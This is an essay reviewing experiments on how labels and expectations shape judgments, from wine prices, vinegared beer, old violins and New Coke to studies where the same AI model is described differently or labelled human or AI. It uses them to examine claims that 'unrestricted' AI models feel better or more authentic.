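The high price raised ratings only slightly above the blind rating, while the low price lowered them by 0.83 points. The blind tasting came later and outside the scanner, so something other than price may have contributed to these differences. Still, the result suggests another explanation for the appeal of unrestricted AI models. Users may enjoy the unrestricted model about as much as they would with no label, but rate the standard model lower because they think it is censored. Researchers could test this by including a group that sees no label.

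### Learning about the vinegar before or after

A label could change how something tastes to people, or only how they judge it afterwards. Lee, Frederick and Ariely (2006) distinguished between these possibilities in *Try it, you'll like it* by varying when people received the information.

Participants tried two beers. One was ordinary Budweiser or Samuel Adams. The other, which the researchers called "MIT brew", was the same beer with a few drops of balsamic vinegar. When the researchers asked a separate group whether vinegar would improve beer, 80% expected it to taste worse. The researchers divided the tasters into three groups:

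- The blind group never heard about the vinegar before choosing.
- The "before" group heard about it and then tasted the beers.
- The "after" group tasted the beers, heard about the vinegar, and then said which beer they preferred.

In the blind group, about 60% preferred the beer with vinegar. The "after" group preferred it slightly less often, but the difference was not significant. The "before" group preferred it significantly less often.

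If people had simply counted the vinegar against the beer, it should have mattered about as much whenever they heard about it. Both groups knew the same facts when they chose. The only difference was that the "before" group also knew them while drinking, so Lee and colleagues concluded that the information had changed the experience itself. Demand characteristics are a less convincing explanation, since people who wanted to give the expected answer could have done so in either group.

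Williams (2007), in *The Effects of Expectations on Perception*, raises several objections. One is that the groups had different expectations even apart from the vinegar. The blind and "after" groups tasted a new beer called "MIT brew", which may have sounded intriguing, while the "before" group knew it was just Budweiser with vinegar in it, and some participants said Budweiser did not deserve to be called beer. Another objection is that people who dread the taste of vinegar may swallow quickly and notice less of the flavour. Expectations would still have changed their experience, but by changing how they drank the beer.

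Williams also found in a pilot study that many people blurted out their preference as soon as they had tasted both samples. Another possible explanation for the result is therefore that some members of the "after" group privately picked a favourite before they heard about the vinegar, and then stood by it. If so, the effect of timing would be weaker evidence about taste.

To deal with some of these problems, Williams set up a free lemonade stand beside a path in Somerville, Massachusetts. Seventy-five people chose between regular lemonade and a slightly diluted version. Williams called both "samples of lemonade" and did not say in advance what the question would be. Of those who heard nothing about the dilution, 50% chose the diluted version, compared with 54% of those who heard beforehand and 60% of those who heard afterwards. None of these differences was significant.

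This is only weak evidence against Lee and colleagues. The groups were small, and a jogger on a hot day might be pleased to hear that a drink is diluted, whereas most people dislike the idea of vinegar in beer. The men's choices did resemble the pattern in the beer experiment, but only five men were told afterwards. The beer experiment is still good reason to think that information matters more when people get it before tasting, though it doesn't show how much of the change is in the taste and how much is in the way people drink.

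Users of unrestricted AI models are nearly always like the "before" group, because they have read the model's name and description by the time they type their first message. Hiding the name just before they give a rating would not undo its influence on how they read the replies.

### Old and new violins

Many violinists believe that the violins Antonio Stradivari and Giuseppe Guarneri made in Italy three centuries ago sound better than modern ones. Players form this opinion over years of practice, so blind tests of violins can help show whether expertise protects people from the influence of a name.

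Acoustics researcher Claudia Fritz and violin maker Joseph Curtin ran the first of three blind studies at a competition in Indianapolis in 2010. They asked 21 violinists, most of them experienced professionals, to compare three new violins with two by Stradivari and one by Guarneri, according to The Strad. The players generally preferred the new instruments and could not reliably tell which were old. One of them, John Soloninka, had expected to hear the difference. After reading a record of his comments while playing, he wrote that it was "hilarious how wrong my impressions were", according to National Geographic's *Violinists can't tell the difference between Stradivarius violins and new ones* (2012).

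In the first study, each violinist had only an hour, in a hotel room. For their second, *Soloist evaluations of six Old Italian and six new violins* (2014), Fritz, Curtin and colleagues gave ten renowned soloists more violins to play, first in a rehearsal room and later in a concert hall. Six soloists chose a new violin and four chose an old one. Ten coin tosses give six or more heads 38% of the time, so this result alone is poor evidence that new violins are better. It does count against the idea that old violins are so much better that any great player will pick one. The soloists also did no better than chance when they guessed which violins were old. Violinist.com published an article on the study, *Violinists can't tell a Strad from a new violin* (2014), whose full title describes this part as a "30-second guessing game".

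Bibliolore's *Roll over, Stradivari?* (2017) reports that in the third study, three new violins projected better than three by Stradivari, with or without an orchestra. Listeners generally preferred the new violins but could not reliably tell new from old.

People can prefer new violins without being able to tell which ones are new, because hearing that two violins differ is easier than knowing which of them is 300 years old. A listener might do well in an ABX test with two violins and still fail to sort a dozen into old and new. Similarly, a user might notice that two AI models write differently without knowing which one is unrestricted. Researchers should decide which of these abilities they want to test, because people who can't identify which category each item belongs to may still be able to tell the items apart.

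There are other reasons for caution. The news report *Ditch the Stradivarius?* (2017) notes that one of the researchers worked for a studio that builds violins and another for a company that makes strings. *Materials Engineering of Violin Soundboards by Stradivari and Guarneri* objects that listeners at a live test have to remember one violin while they hear the next, and that the two may not be equally loud. It cites a blind test with recordings, in which listeners could switch back and forth freely and favoured the Stradivari violins. Differences in loudness are less of a problem in judging how well a violin projects, since loudness is part of what listeners are judging. Whether old or new violins have better tone is still unsettled, but the blind studies do undermine the confidence of players who think they can recognise a Stradivarius by its sound.

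### New Coke and the trouble with a sip

Critics of blind tests often say that nobody uses a product the way a test requires. Schmidt and colleagues, for example, gave people wine through a tube, 1.25 millilitres (a quarter of a teaspoon) at a time. People who like a drink in that amount may not like a whole glass of it.

The best-known example is New Coke. In the early 1980s Pepsi was advertising its wins over Coke in blind taste tests. The Coca-Cola Company developed a sweeter formula and tried it on nearly 200,000 people, who in blind tests tended to prefer it to both Pepsi and the old Coke. The company replaced the old formula in April 1985. Customers protested so strongly that it brought back the original in July as Coca-Cola Classic, which soon outsold the new version.

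One explanation is that people prefer a sweeter drink when they take a sip but tire of it over a whole can. If so, the blind tests were too short, and the company could have learned more by sending people home with several weeks' supply in plain cans.

Another explanation is that drinkers valued Coke's history as well as its flavour. The experiment with labelled and unlabelled cups of Coke shows how much the brand can matter. But New Coke had the brand name too, so this explanation works only if people were attached to the original recipe, or to the idea that it had never changed.

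The tests may also have measured the wrong thing. A person can slightly prefer the new drink in a test and still be angry to lose the old one. A test that counts choices also gives a mild preference the same weight as a strong one. If 55 people out of 100 find the new drink a little better and 45 find it much worse, the new drink wins the test, but the company loses 45 customers. The company changed the recipe, announced the change and withdrew the old drink all at once, so the protests and sales figures cannot show which explanation is right.

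Blind tests sometimes predict what people buy. In *Consumer Misinformation and the Brand Premium*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and Sanders (2018) ran blind tests in a shop, comparing its own-brand foods with leading national brands. Shoppers thought they were unlikely to choose the shop's products, but a large majority did. Over the following week, those products' market share rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 8%. The increase later shrank to 8 points, which the researchers attribute to shoppers gradually forgetting what they had learned.

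A sip may be too short to judge a drink, but blind tests can last longer. Allison and Uhl's volunteers drank their beer at home, and the microdosers in the previous section took unmarked capsules for four weeks during their ordinary lives. Someone who suspects that an unrestricted AI model shows its advantages only in long conversations can ask for a longer blind trial.

Another reply to blind tests is that the pleasure people get from a brand is part of what they pay for. Goldstein and colleagues accept that the enjoyment of wine depends on its price and presentation as well as its taste and smell. If a person enjoys a $10 wine more because they think it cost $90, the extra enjoyment is real. One violinist in the Indianapolis study still cared about a violin's origin after choosing a new one by its sound. When asked where it was made, he smiled and said he hoped it was an old Italian.

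That is a good reason not to tell people they are wrong to enjoy something. But it isn't evidence that the wine or the violin is better in itself, because a false label could create the same extra pleasure, and learning the truth would remove it. People who don't know about the label don't get the extra pleasure. CNRS's *Sound projection* advises soloists to play new violins in competitions, provided that the jury doesn't know which instruments they are using. Likewise, a person who chats with an unrestricted model for company may get real enjoyment from its reputation, but a colleague who receives an email the model wrote doesn't share that enjoyment.

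## Experiments that describe the same AI in different ways

In the wine and cola experiments, researchers served the same drink under different names. Others have done the same with AI, giving everyone the same system but describing it differently to different groups. Some have also used a sham condition, in which they tell people about an AI or a feature that isn't there. Their descriptions, such as "flagship", "advanced" and "new", concern a system's ability, not its freedom from restrictions. The experiments still help explain when a belief about a model changes people's opinion of it and when that belief wears off.

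### Help from an AI that isn't there

*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments, with 369 and 100 participants, in which people solved word puzzles and some were told that an AI was adapting the interface to help them. There was no AI, and everyone's puzzles were equally hard. People who believed in the AI expected to do better, and their opinion of it was almost as high after finishing as before. Their scores showed no sign of a benefit.

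Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, describe an experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues in which people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had a control setting, whether or not the setting worked. Similarly, people who choose an unrestricted model or write a persona for an ordinary one may enjoy the feeling of control as well as the replies.

In 2023, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues told people that a mental health chatbot was caring, that it was manipulative, or that it had no motives, according to Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023). Everyone then used the same chatbot, which ran on GPT-3. Afterwards, most people who expected a caring AI said it was caring, and those told it had no motives said it had none. People who expected bad intentions described a more negative experience, Scientific American reports.

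Pataranutaporn calls AI "a mirror". A chatbot's replies depend on what the user types, so a person who expects sympathy may write more openly and get a more sympathetic reply. Something similar may have happened to the user on OpenAI's forum who suggested a "subtle uncertainty" to the model and then got a reply that expressed one. Even when researchers use the same model for every conversation, its replies can differ. Part of a label effect may therefore come from real differences in the replies, because the label changed what the user wrote.

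People can also hold beliefs about AI that a description fails to change. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, Kloft and colleagues (2024) gave participants a letter-recognition task. Participants did the task once alone and once with a supposed AI assistant, according to Aalto University's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*. The researchers told some participants that the AI would improve their performance and others that it would harm their performance. Both groups expected to do well with the AI, and both did somewhat better when they thought it was running. Their speed and accuracy suggested that they were taking in information faster. A second study confirmed that the negative description did not lower expectations.

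Researchers testing whether calling a standard model "censored" lowers its ratings should first check that the label lowers expectations. If it doesn't, they can't tell from equal ratings whether lower expectations would have mattered.

### A flagship name on an older model

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people use one model under another's name. They recruited 162 people in the United States through an online research platform and gave each person one of six models. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.

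Each participant saw a page that gave a model's name, release year, and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third saw an accurate page. Another third saw the page of a stronger model from the same company, which oversold the model they were given. The rest saw the page of a weaker model, which undersold it.

Participants then worked with the model on three tasks, for at least five minutes each. They tried to recreate a picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and made up funny acronyms from sets of letters. The best entry in each task won $10. Participants rated the model's usefulness and ease of use on one questionnaire and its intelligence on another, both before and after the tasks. The average ratings beforehand were:

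| Page shown | Usefulness and ease (1 to 5) | Intelligence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger model | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| The true model | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| A weaker model | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The gap between the oversold and undersold groups was 0.43 standard deviations for usefulness and 0.66 for intelligence. A gap of 0.66 means the average person in the oversold group expected more intelligence than about three quarters of the undersold group did. Most of this gap came from low ratings in the undersold group, while the oversold group was not significantly above the group with accurate pages. Similarly, in the wine experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, the cheap price tag lowered ratings more than the expensive one raised them.

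The description of the procedure places the first questionnaires before the introductory page, which casts doubt on these numbers. The appendix reprints the questions but does not settle the order. If participants did answer first, the page cannot have caused the differences between the groups, and they must be due to chance. Chance would produce a gap as large as the one for intelligence in only about 1 in 1,100 studies. Elsewhere, Morabito and colleagues treat the first ratings as proof that the page worked, so a mistake in the write-up is the more likely explanation. The order matters because all their conclusions about changes in opinion depend on these ratings.

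The researchers had GPT-5 score the quality of every picture, message and set of acronyms. Each step up in the true model raised quality by 0.44 standard deviations. The description made no statistically significant difference. Its estimated effect was 0.14 standard deviations per step from undersold to accurate to oversold. The reported figures imply a margin of error from about −0.1 to 0.4, so the description could still have a modest effect on quality.

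The description did seem to change how people worked, especially on the acronyms. The oversold group sent more messages and sent them faster, but wrote less in each. The undersold group sent fewer, longer messages and built on the model's suggestions more often. Morabito and colleagues think the oversold group kept asking again because the model was not giving them what they had been led to expect.

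But the groups also had different models. Participants could only be oversold a model if their company had a stronger one, so two thirds of the oversold group used the weakest of the three models and none used the strongest. The undersold group had the reverse pattern. The analysis of quality adjusts for this, but the comparison of messages uses unadjusted group averages, so it could partly reflect the models themselves. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 has a reason to keep asking for a funnier acronym, whatever the introductory page said.

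Another problem is that everyone did the acronym task last. The difference between groups may have been largest there because the task was so open-ended or because the effect of the description had built up over the session. Morabito and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate these explanations.

### Whether the description survived use

Expectation-disconfirmation theory, which Richard Oliver developed for consumer products, holds that satisfaction depends on the gap between what people expected and what they think they got. In 2001 Anol Bhattacherjee used it to explain why people keep using an information system. If satisfaction depended only on this gap, a company would do best to promise little.

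Expectations can also pull a judgment towards themselves, which is called assimilation. The beer drinkers who disliked the vinegar only when they knew about it beforehand may be an example. The opposite effect is contrast, in which a disappointed person rates a product lower than they would have if they had expected nothing special. A long-standing suggestion is that small gaps between expectation and experience lead to assimilation and large ones lead to contrast.

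A simple equation covers both cases. Let Q be the rating that a person would give a model without any description, E the rating they expected to give, and R their final rating:

R = Q + w(E − Q)

The number w measures how strongly the expectation influences the final rating. It is positive for assimilation, negative for contrast, and zero if the expectation has worn off. Suppose two people use the same model, which both would rate 6 without a description. One expects an 8 and the other expects a 4. Their final ratings are:

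| | Expected 8 | Expected 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Assimilation (w = 0.25) | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| No lasting effect (w = 0) | 6 | 6 |
| Contrast (w = −0.25) | 5.5 | 6.5 |

In every row, the person with high expectations lowers their rating and the person with low expectations raises theirs. The final ratings, not the direction of these changes, show whether the description had any lasting effect.

Morabito and colleagues found the pattern that appears in all three rows. Ratings fell in the oversold group and rose in the undersold group, and they changed more when the description was further from the truth. They write that the gap between the groups did not fully close. A remaining gap would be assimilation, but they do not report the groups' average final ratings or test whether the gap was significant. In one summary, they write that oversold users rated models "more favorably before use and less favorably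 after", which could mean that these users' ratings fell or that they ended up below the undersold group's.

A comparison of final ratings would also need to account for the groups having used different models. If the oversold and undersold groups gave equal final ratings, for example, the flattering description might have made up for a weaker model. The researchers showed each of the six models under three different names, so they have the data to settle this. They could compare the final ratings of people who used GPT-4 under the names GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5, and do the same for the other models.

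The researchers also looked for what predicted each person's change of opinion:

| Predictor | Change in usefulness rating | Change in intelligence rating |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the results | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Gain in confidence at the tasks | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

These figures work like correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. All except the two for quality were statistically significant. Morabito and colleagues conclude that people judge a model by their experience of using it and not by what they produce with it.

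The link with met expectations is partly a matter of definition, because a person who says that a model exceeded their expectations has nearly said that their opinion of it went up. The researchers reply that participants answered the two sets of questions at different times and on different scales. They also point out that confidence concerns the user's ability, not the model's. This second reply is stronger, because a user can be more confident without thinking the model more intelligent. But the researchers didn't assign confidence at random, so a pleasant session might have raised both confidence and ratings without either causing the other.

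The lack of a link with quality is harder to interpret because quality was hard to measure. Three people rated a sample of the work without knowing which model or description was behind each entry. GPT-5's scores had an average correlation of only 0.30 with theirs (0.58 for pictures, 0.17 for messages and 0.16 for acronyms). The human raters agreed with one another no better on average, so GPT-5 wasn't an unusually poor judge. Its scores were good enough to detect the difference between stronger and weaker models across a whole group, but they are a rough guide to any one person's work.

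Measurement error makes real relationships look weaker. Suppose changes of opinion correlate at 0.3 with the true quality of people's work, and GPT-5's scores correlate at 0.5 with that quality. The correlation between changes of opinion and GPT-5's scores would be about 0.15, and a study of 162 people would fail to detect it about half the time.

Morabito and colleagues also conclude that the preference data behind public leaderboards partly measure how well companies manage expectations, which goes beyond what their experiment shows. On the leaderboard they name, Chatbot Arena, people compare replies from two models and vote before they see the models' names. Participants in the experiment saw a name and a set of scores before they typed anything. They were closer to people who post reviews of a model they chose themselves, as most people who praise unrestricted models do.

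### Three stars or five

Klesel and Messer's own experiment tested whether people would choose an AI model that uses less energy. They showed 365 people in the United Kingdom two versions of a fictional model called GREGALE, both of which were secretly GPT-4o mini. One version had five stars out of five for performance and the other had three.

The researchers also showed 173 of the participants an energy grade like those on household appliances in the European Union. The five-star version had a poor grade (F) and the three-star version had a good one (B). Fewer than 5% of people who saw only the stars chose the three-star version, compared with 39% of those who also saw the energy grades.

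Among the people who saw energy grades, those who chose the three-star version reported lower median satisfaction than those who chose the five-star version (5.33 vs. 6.00) and gave a lower median quality rating (5.00 vs. 5.33). Both differences were significant. The two groups sent similar numbers of prompts of similar length, so lower use doesn't appear to explain the lower ratings.

Everyone used the same model, so the difference fits a label effect. But Klesel and Messer let participants choose, so the 68 people who picked three stars may have differed from the 105 who picked five. Energy grades had more influence on people with strong environmental attitudes, who may be less enthusiastic about AI in general and would then rate any chatbot lower. Klesel and Messer excluded participants who saw only stars to reduce this problem, but the rest had still chosen for themselves.

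Comparing everyone who saw energy grades with everyone who didn't would preserve the random assignment. If three stars make people less satisfied, the first group should be less satisfied on average, because more of its members chose three stars. But the difference would be hard to detect, because the energy grades changed the choices of only about 35 people in 100. A drop of two thirds of a point among those people would lower the group's average by about a quarter of a point. It would be simpler to randomly assign each participant to the three-star or the five-star version.

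People who use unrestricted models have chosen them. If they are more satisfied than people who use standard models, part of the difference may come from the kind of person who looks for an unrestricted model. Any such effect would remain even if the label influenced no one.

### A mouse with imaginary AI

The label "AI" influenced final ratings much less in an experiment by von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*. AI washing is the practice of exaggerating how much AI a product contains. Twenty-eight students used the same ordinary office mouse in three rounds, in varying order. In one round, the researchers made no claims about the mouse. In another, students read in a pop-up that machine learning would smooth out jerky movements and speed up long ones. In the remaining round, they rested their left hand on a fake sensor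 that supposedly let an AI adjust the cursor to their heart rate and perspiration. The researchers staged a small connection error to make this setup more realistic.

The students clicked back and forth between targets of different sizes and distances. This is a standard test based on Fitts' law, a formula for how long it takes to point at something. The difficulty of a movement, in bits, is:

difficulty = log₂(2 × distance ÷ width of target)

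A target 2 centimetres wide and 16 centimetres away has a difficulty of log₂(16), or 4 bits. The time that people need rises in a nearly straight line with difficulty. The lines that the researchers fitted predict 0.78 seconds for a 4-bit movement with the ordinary mouse, 0.77 with the "predictive" mouse and 0.76 with the "biosensor" mouse. The other results were:

| | Ordinary | "Predictive AI" | "Biosensor AI" |
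|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1 to 7) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Perceived workload (0 to 100) | 39.2 | 37.6 | 35.7 |
| Perceived usability (0 to 100) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 73.3 |
| Missed clicks | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |

The students expected to do much better with AI, but they did not perform significantly better or report significantly less work. The mouse with the most elaborate description received the lowest usability scores. One statistical test found a significant difference in usability, but another, better suited to the data, did not. With 28 participants, the experiment could reliably detect only medium or large effects, so it may have missed a small placebo effect.

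In interviews afterwards, however, most students said they had noticed the AI's support and called the predictive mouse "smoother" and "faster". One liked not having to make such large hand movements. A few complained that the cursor overshot the target, as it might have if the mouse had really accelerated it. Nobody suspected a trick, though several wondered whether practice explained the improvement.

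The students may have had experiences that the questionnaires missed, or the interview may have encouraged them to find something to say about the AI. The wording of the questions may also explain the mismatch. Before each round, the researchers asked students how they would do compared with the other set-ups, but in the questionnaires afterwards, students rated only the set-up they had just used. A student who found the predictive mouse slightly better might say so in a comparison but give both mice the same score.

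Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, asked 48 people to directly compare pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The two products in each pair worked identically but had different colours or fonts, and the researchers called one "old" and the other "new". They varied which version got which label, so the colours and fonts could not explain the overall result.

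Depending on the product, up to 77% of participants preferred the version labelled "new". Ratings differed much less. The "new" search engine scored up to 7.1% higher, and participants rated whichever chatbot they preferred up to 11.6% higher than the other. The label also somewhat influenced performance, since participants missed 9.7% fewer targets with the "new" mouse and made up to 7.2% fewer errors with the "new" keyboard.

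As with New Coke, counting choices gives a mild preference the same weight as a strong one, so most people may choose the "new" product even if they would score the two almost equally. Demand characteristics may also contribute, because anyone who tests an "old" and a "new" product can guess which one the researcher hopes will win. Ma and colleagues cite Dell and colleagues, who found that people shown two identical products tended to prefer the one they thought the researcher had made.

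### Advice from a basic or an advanced AI

People often use AI for advice whose quality they can't easily check. Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, studied this with 42 students practising for job interviews. Each student answered 13 questions in a mock interview on video, then returned some days later to read an assessment of their answers. The students believed an AI had produced it, but trained human coders had scored the answers and chosen the advice from a prepared list.

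Half the students read that the AI was a "Basic" model that a graduate student had built from 150 interview transcripts. The other half read that it was an "Advanced" model that Meta had built from 63 million news articles as well as interviews. Everyone had to pass a short quiz on the description before continuing.

The students rated how concise and how anxious they had sounded in six of their answers, before they read about the AI and again after they saw its scores. This let the researchers measure how far the scores changed the students' ratings, excluding cases where the two were close from the start. Students with the "advanced" AI moved their ratings further towards its scores and ended up closer to them. They also agreed more with its written advice and were more willing to apply it. Their reported trust in the system and their willingness to use it again were not significantly higher.

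Testing six outcomes makes it more likely that at least one will be significant by chance. Under a strict correction for this, only the two findings about the students' ratings of themselves would remain significant. These findings also depend least on what students said about the AI, because the researchers calculated them from ratings of the interview answers.

The students may have been reasonable to rely on the description, even though it was false. Someone who can't judge how anxious they sounded has good reason to give more weight to a system built by experts from a large amount of data. Such a description can be good evidence about whether advice is sound, but it is poor evidence about whether a conversation was interesting, because the person who had the conversation already knows.

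People's opinions of a system and their use of its advice can also change separately. According to von Felten and colleagues, Leffrang and Mueller called an ordinary statistical model "AI" and found that people thought differently of it but followed its advice no more than before. Chu and colleagues found that the AI had more influence on the students' judgments, but the students' trust did not increase significantly. A survey that measures only trust could miss the effect of a model's label.

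The largest of these studies, *From Expectation to Evaluation* (Sun, Dillion and colleagues, 2026), reports two experiments with a combined sample of 1,260. Participants read introductory statements that raised or lowered their expectations, then rated suggestions. They rated suggestions of equal quality higher when they expected more of them, and the distortion grew with the gap between expectation and quality.

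Both findings fit the equation above with a positive w, because w(E − Q) grows with the gap. They are evidence for assimilation, and they concern people's ratings of the suggestions themselves, unlike the changes of opinion in the experiment by Morabito and colleagues. Sun and colleagues found similar effects in language models, and *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) also found that false model names shifted AI judges' scores. Labels can also state whether a person or an AI produced something, and *Label Effects* (2026) reports that people rely heavily on such labels when judging trust.

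### When expectations reach the final rating

These results differ partly because people can see how well they are doing in some tasks but not in others. A person who misses a target with a mouse sees the miss at once, regardless of what they read in the pop-up window. People get no such feedback on whether an acronym is funny or an interview answer sounded anxious, so they have more reason to rely on what they know about the source. In the equation, w should be close to zero when the task gives clear feedback and larger when it doesn't.

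The evidence mostly agrees with this. Being told they had help from an AI that did not exist raised people's expectations but did not improve their scores on word puzzles or pointing tasks, while the "advanced" label changed how students judged their own interviews. In the experiment by Morabito and colleagues, the description significantly affected whether the model met expectations only on the acronym task, where the undersold group was the most pleasantly surprised. However, the acronym task came last, and the undersold group mostly had better models.

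Expectations sometimes affect performance too. The participants in the letter-recognition experiment did somewhat better with a sham AI, and people made fewer errors with the "new" mouse and keyboard. Attention and effort can improve results in all of these tasks, and a person who feels well equipped may concentrate harder. Similarly, someone who thinks they have an exceptional model might write a more careful prompt and get a reply that really is better because of their own effort.

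Von Felten and colleagues suggest that familiarity might also protect people. Most people know what an ordinary mouse feels like and can notice that an "AI" mouse feels the same, but they have nothing to compare a new kind of product with. However, the mice and keyboards in the experiment by Ma and colleagues were familiar too, and the label "new" still made people prefer them. People who were more open to new technology were not protected either.

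Morabito and colleagues tested whether the introductory page influenced people less if they used chatbots often or felt comfortable with AI. They found no significant difference, although a study of this size could have missed one. General experience with chatbots also differs from knowing a particular model. Someone who has used a standard model every day for a year may notice that the "unrestricted" version writes exactly the same way, which a newcomer could not.

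No experiment has varied both the task and people's familiarity with the model while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could recruit regular users and newcomers, give them all the standard model, and tell half of each group that it was unrestricted. Each person would work on arithmetic problems and have an open-ended conversation, in random order, and then rate the model on both. If clear results and familiarity make people less susceptible to the false label, it should affect newcomers' ratings of the conversation most.

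Many of the strongest claims for unrestricted models are also made under those conditions. People who call a model deeper or more honest are usually judging conversation, which has no correct answers to check against, and they have often only just discovered the model. Nearly all the experiments so far measured opinions within a single session, so they can't show how long such an impression would last.

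## How beliefs about origin shape judgments of authenticity

The labels in the previous section mostly described how capable an AI was. Users who call an unrestricted model more authentic are judging something other than capability, and "authentic" can mean at least three things.

The word "authentic" can describe an object's origin: an authentic Stradivarius is one that Stradivari made. It can also describe sincerity, a match between what someone says and what they think or feel, as in an authentic apology. People also say that a friend has become more authentic since leaving a job or a marriage, meaning that the friend's behaviour now shows a true self that was there all along.

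### What a reader can judge from the text

Readers can sometimes work out a text's origin. If people and AI models write differently, readers could learn to recognise the difference, and researchers can measure whether they do with a discrimination test. Text is weaker evidence of sincerity than of origin. A grieving friend and a stranger copying from a greeting card can both write "I'm so sorry about your father", so a reader has to know something about the writer to tell which of them means it. A writer's true self is even harder to find in a text, because the reader would need to see how the writer behaves in many situations and then decide which of those behaviours reflect it.

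In experiments that label text as written by a person or an AI, the label's effect on ratings of clarity should be interpreted differently from its effect on ratings of sincerity. If people find a paragraph clearer when they think a person wrote it, the label has distorted their judgment, because the words are equally clear whoever wrote them. If they find it more sincere, they may be reasoning well from false information, because sincerity depends on the author.

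### The same text under a human or an AI label

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, collected 16,200 judgments from online workers who compared a human text with an AI text. The workers chose the more readable of two encyclopedia introductions, the better summary of a news article, or the more persuasive argument. The AI texts came from GPT-4o, Claude 2 and a small Llama model. Some workers saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw the labels "Human Generated" and "AI Generated" the wrong way round. The table gives the share who chose the text that a person had really written:

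| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summary | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasion | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

Without labels, the workers slightly preferred the AI text in every task. With labels, they mostly chose whichever text they thought was human. They chose AI summaries falsely labeled as human 76.5% of the time, and human summaries correctly labeled as human 60.8% of the time.

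In the unlabelled condition, the workers also guessed which text was human. They were right half the time for introductions and arguments, no better than chance, but 56.9% of the time for summaries, a rate that guessing would almost never produce in 1,800 judgments. The AI summaries were longer on average (44 words against 36), which may have helped the workers identify some of them. The workers made this guess before they chose a favourite, so even the unlabelled choices may partly reflect beliefs about origin. Zhu and colleagues counted choices, which doesn't measure how strongly people favoured the human label.

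Ratings show how large the leaning is. In the experiment reported in *Label Effects*, 40 people without medical training each read 12 answers to health questions and rated how far they trusted them, from 1 to 5. Health professionals had written half of the answers and GPT-4o the other half, and the researchers varied the label separately:

| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written by professionals | 3.67 | 3.56 |
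| Written by GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

The human label raised trust by a little over a tenth of a point, and actual AI authorship raised it by almost a quarter of a point. The paper's text describes the true author's effect as the smaller of the two, but these averages show it was larger. They don't show that GPT-4o gave better medical advice, because the readers lacked the training to check it.

Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the label more often when the answer was labeled as human-written, and at the answer itself more often when it was labeled as AI-written. They seem to have read more critically when they trusted the source less. Like the drinkers who knew about the vinegar in their beer, people who see different labels may take in the same answer differently.

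The researchers then gave the same task to eight AI models, because developers often use models to judge other models' writing. All eight rated answers higher under the human label, in most cases significantly, and rated GPT-4o's answers above the professionals'. The researchers also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input, in six models, two of which were among the eight judges. These models gave more weight per word to the label than to the answer, especially with the human label. But a meaningless placeholder in the same position received the most weight, so heavy attention to a label is not evidence that a model trusts it.

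Other experiments have had mixed results on how easily labels influence AI judges. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people and three AI models to evaluate comments that contained logical fallacies. People trusted the faulty arguments more when they thought a human had written them, while the models' judgments stayed fairly stable. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that AI judges favoured work attributed to an expert, then to an unspecified human, then to an AI. The judges hardly ever mentioned the label when they explained their verdicts, so a developer can't rule out a label effect by reading the explanations.

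### Feeling heard by a person or a chatbot

The experiments closest to the claims about unrestricted models concern emotional conversation. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a difficult situation in their lives. Each person then received a reply from either another participant or Microsoft's Bing Chat. Each reply carried a label naming its source, which was correct for some people and false for others.

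The course page *실험 & 통계 분석 실습* reanalyses public data from 455 people, who rated how heard a reply made them feel on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 5.81 when people thought a person had written the reply and 5.13 when they thought an AI had, a label effect of 0.68 points, or 0.49 standard deviations. Replies actually written by Bing Chat averaged 5.74, compared with 5.17 for those written by people. There was no sign of an interaction between the label and the actual author, so the AI's wording helped by about the same amount under either label.

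If the two effects simply add up, the AI should score about 0.1 points lower than people when the labels are truthful (0.57 − 0.68). That is nearly a tie, and *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* confirms that people with accurate labels felt equally heard by either source. An ordinary survey with only accurate labels would have found no difference between people and Bing Chat, and missed two opposing effects of more than half a point each.

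In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) had an AI write every reply to isolate the effect of labeling replies as human or AI. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, people found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them. Participants also found these replies more authentic, according to a summary by the Psychology Department at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

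In the first of these studies, people described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds while a person or an AI supposedly wrote back. Replies labeled "human" were rated 0.34 standard deviations higher than those labeled "AI", so the average "human" rating was above about 63% of the "AI" ratings. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study with 272 people and a different AI model and found an effect of 0.47 standard deviations.

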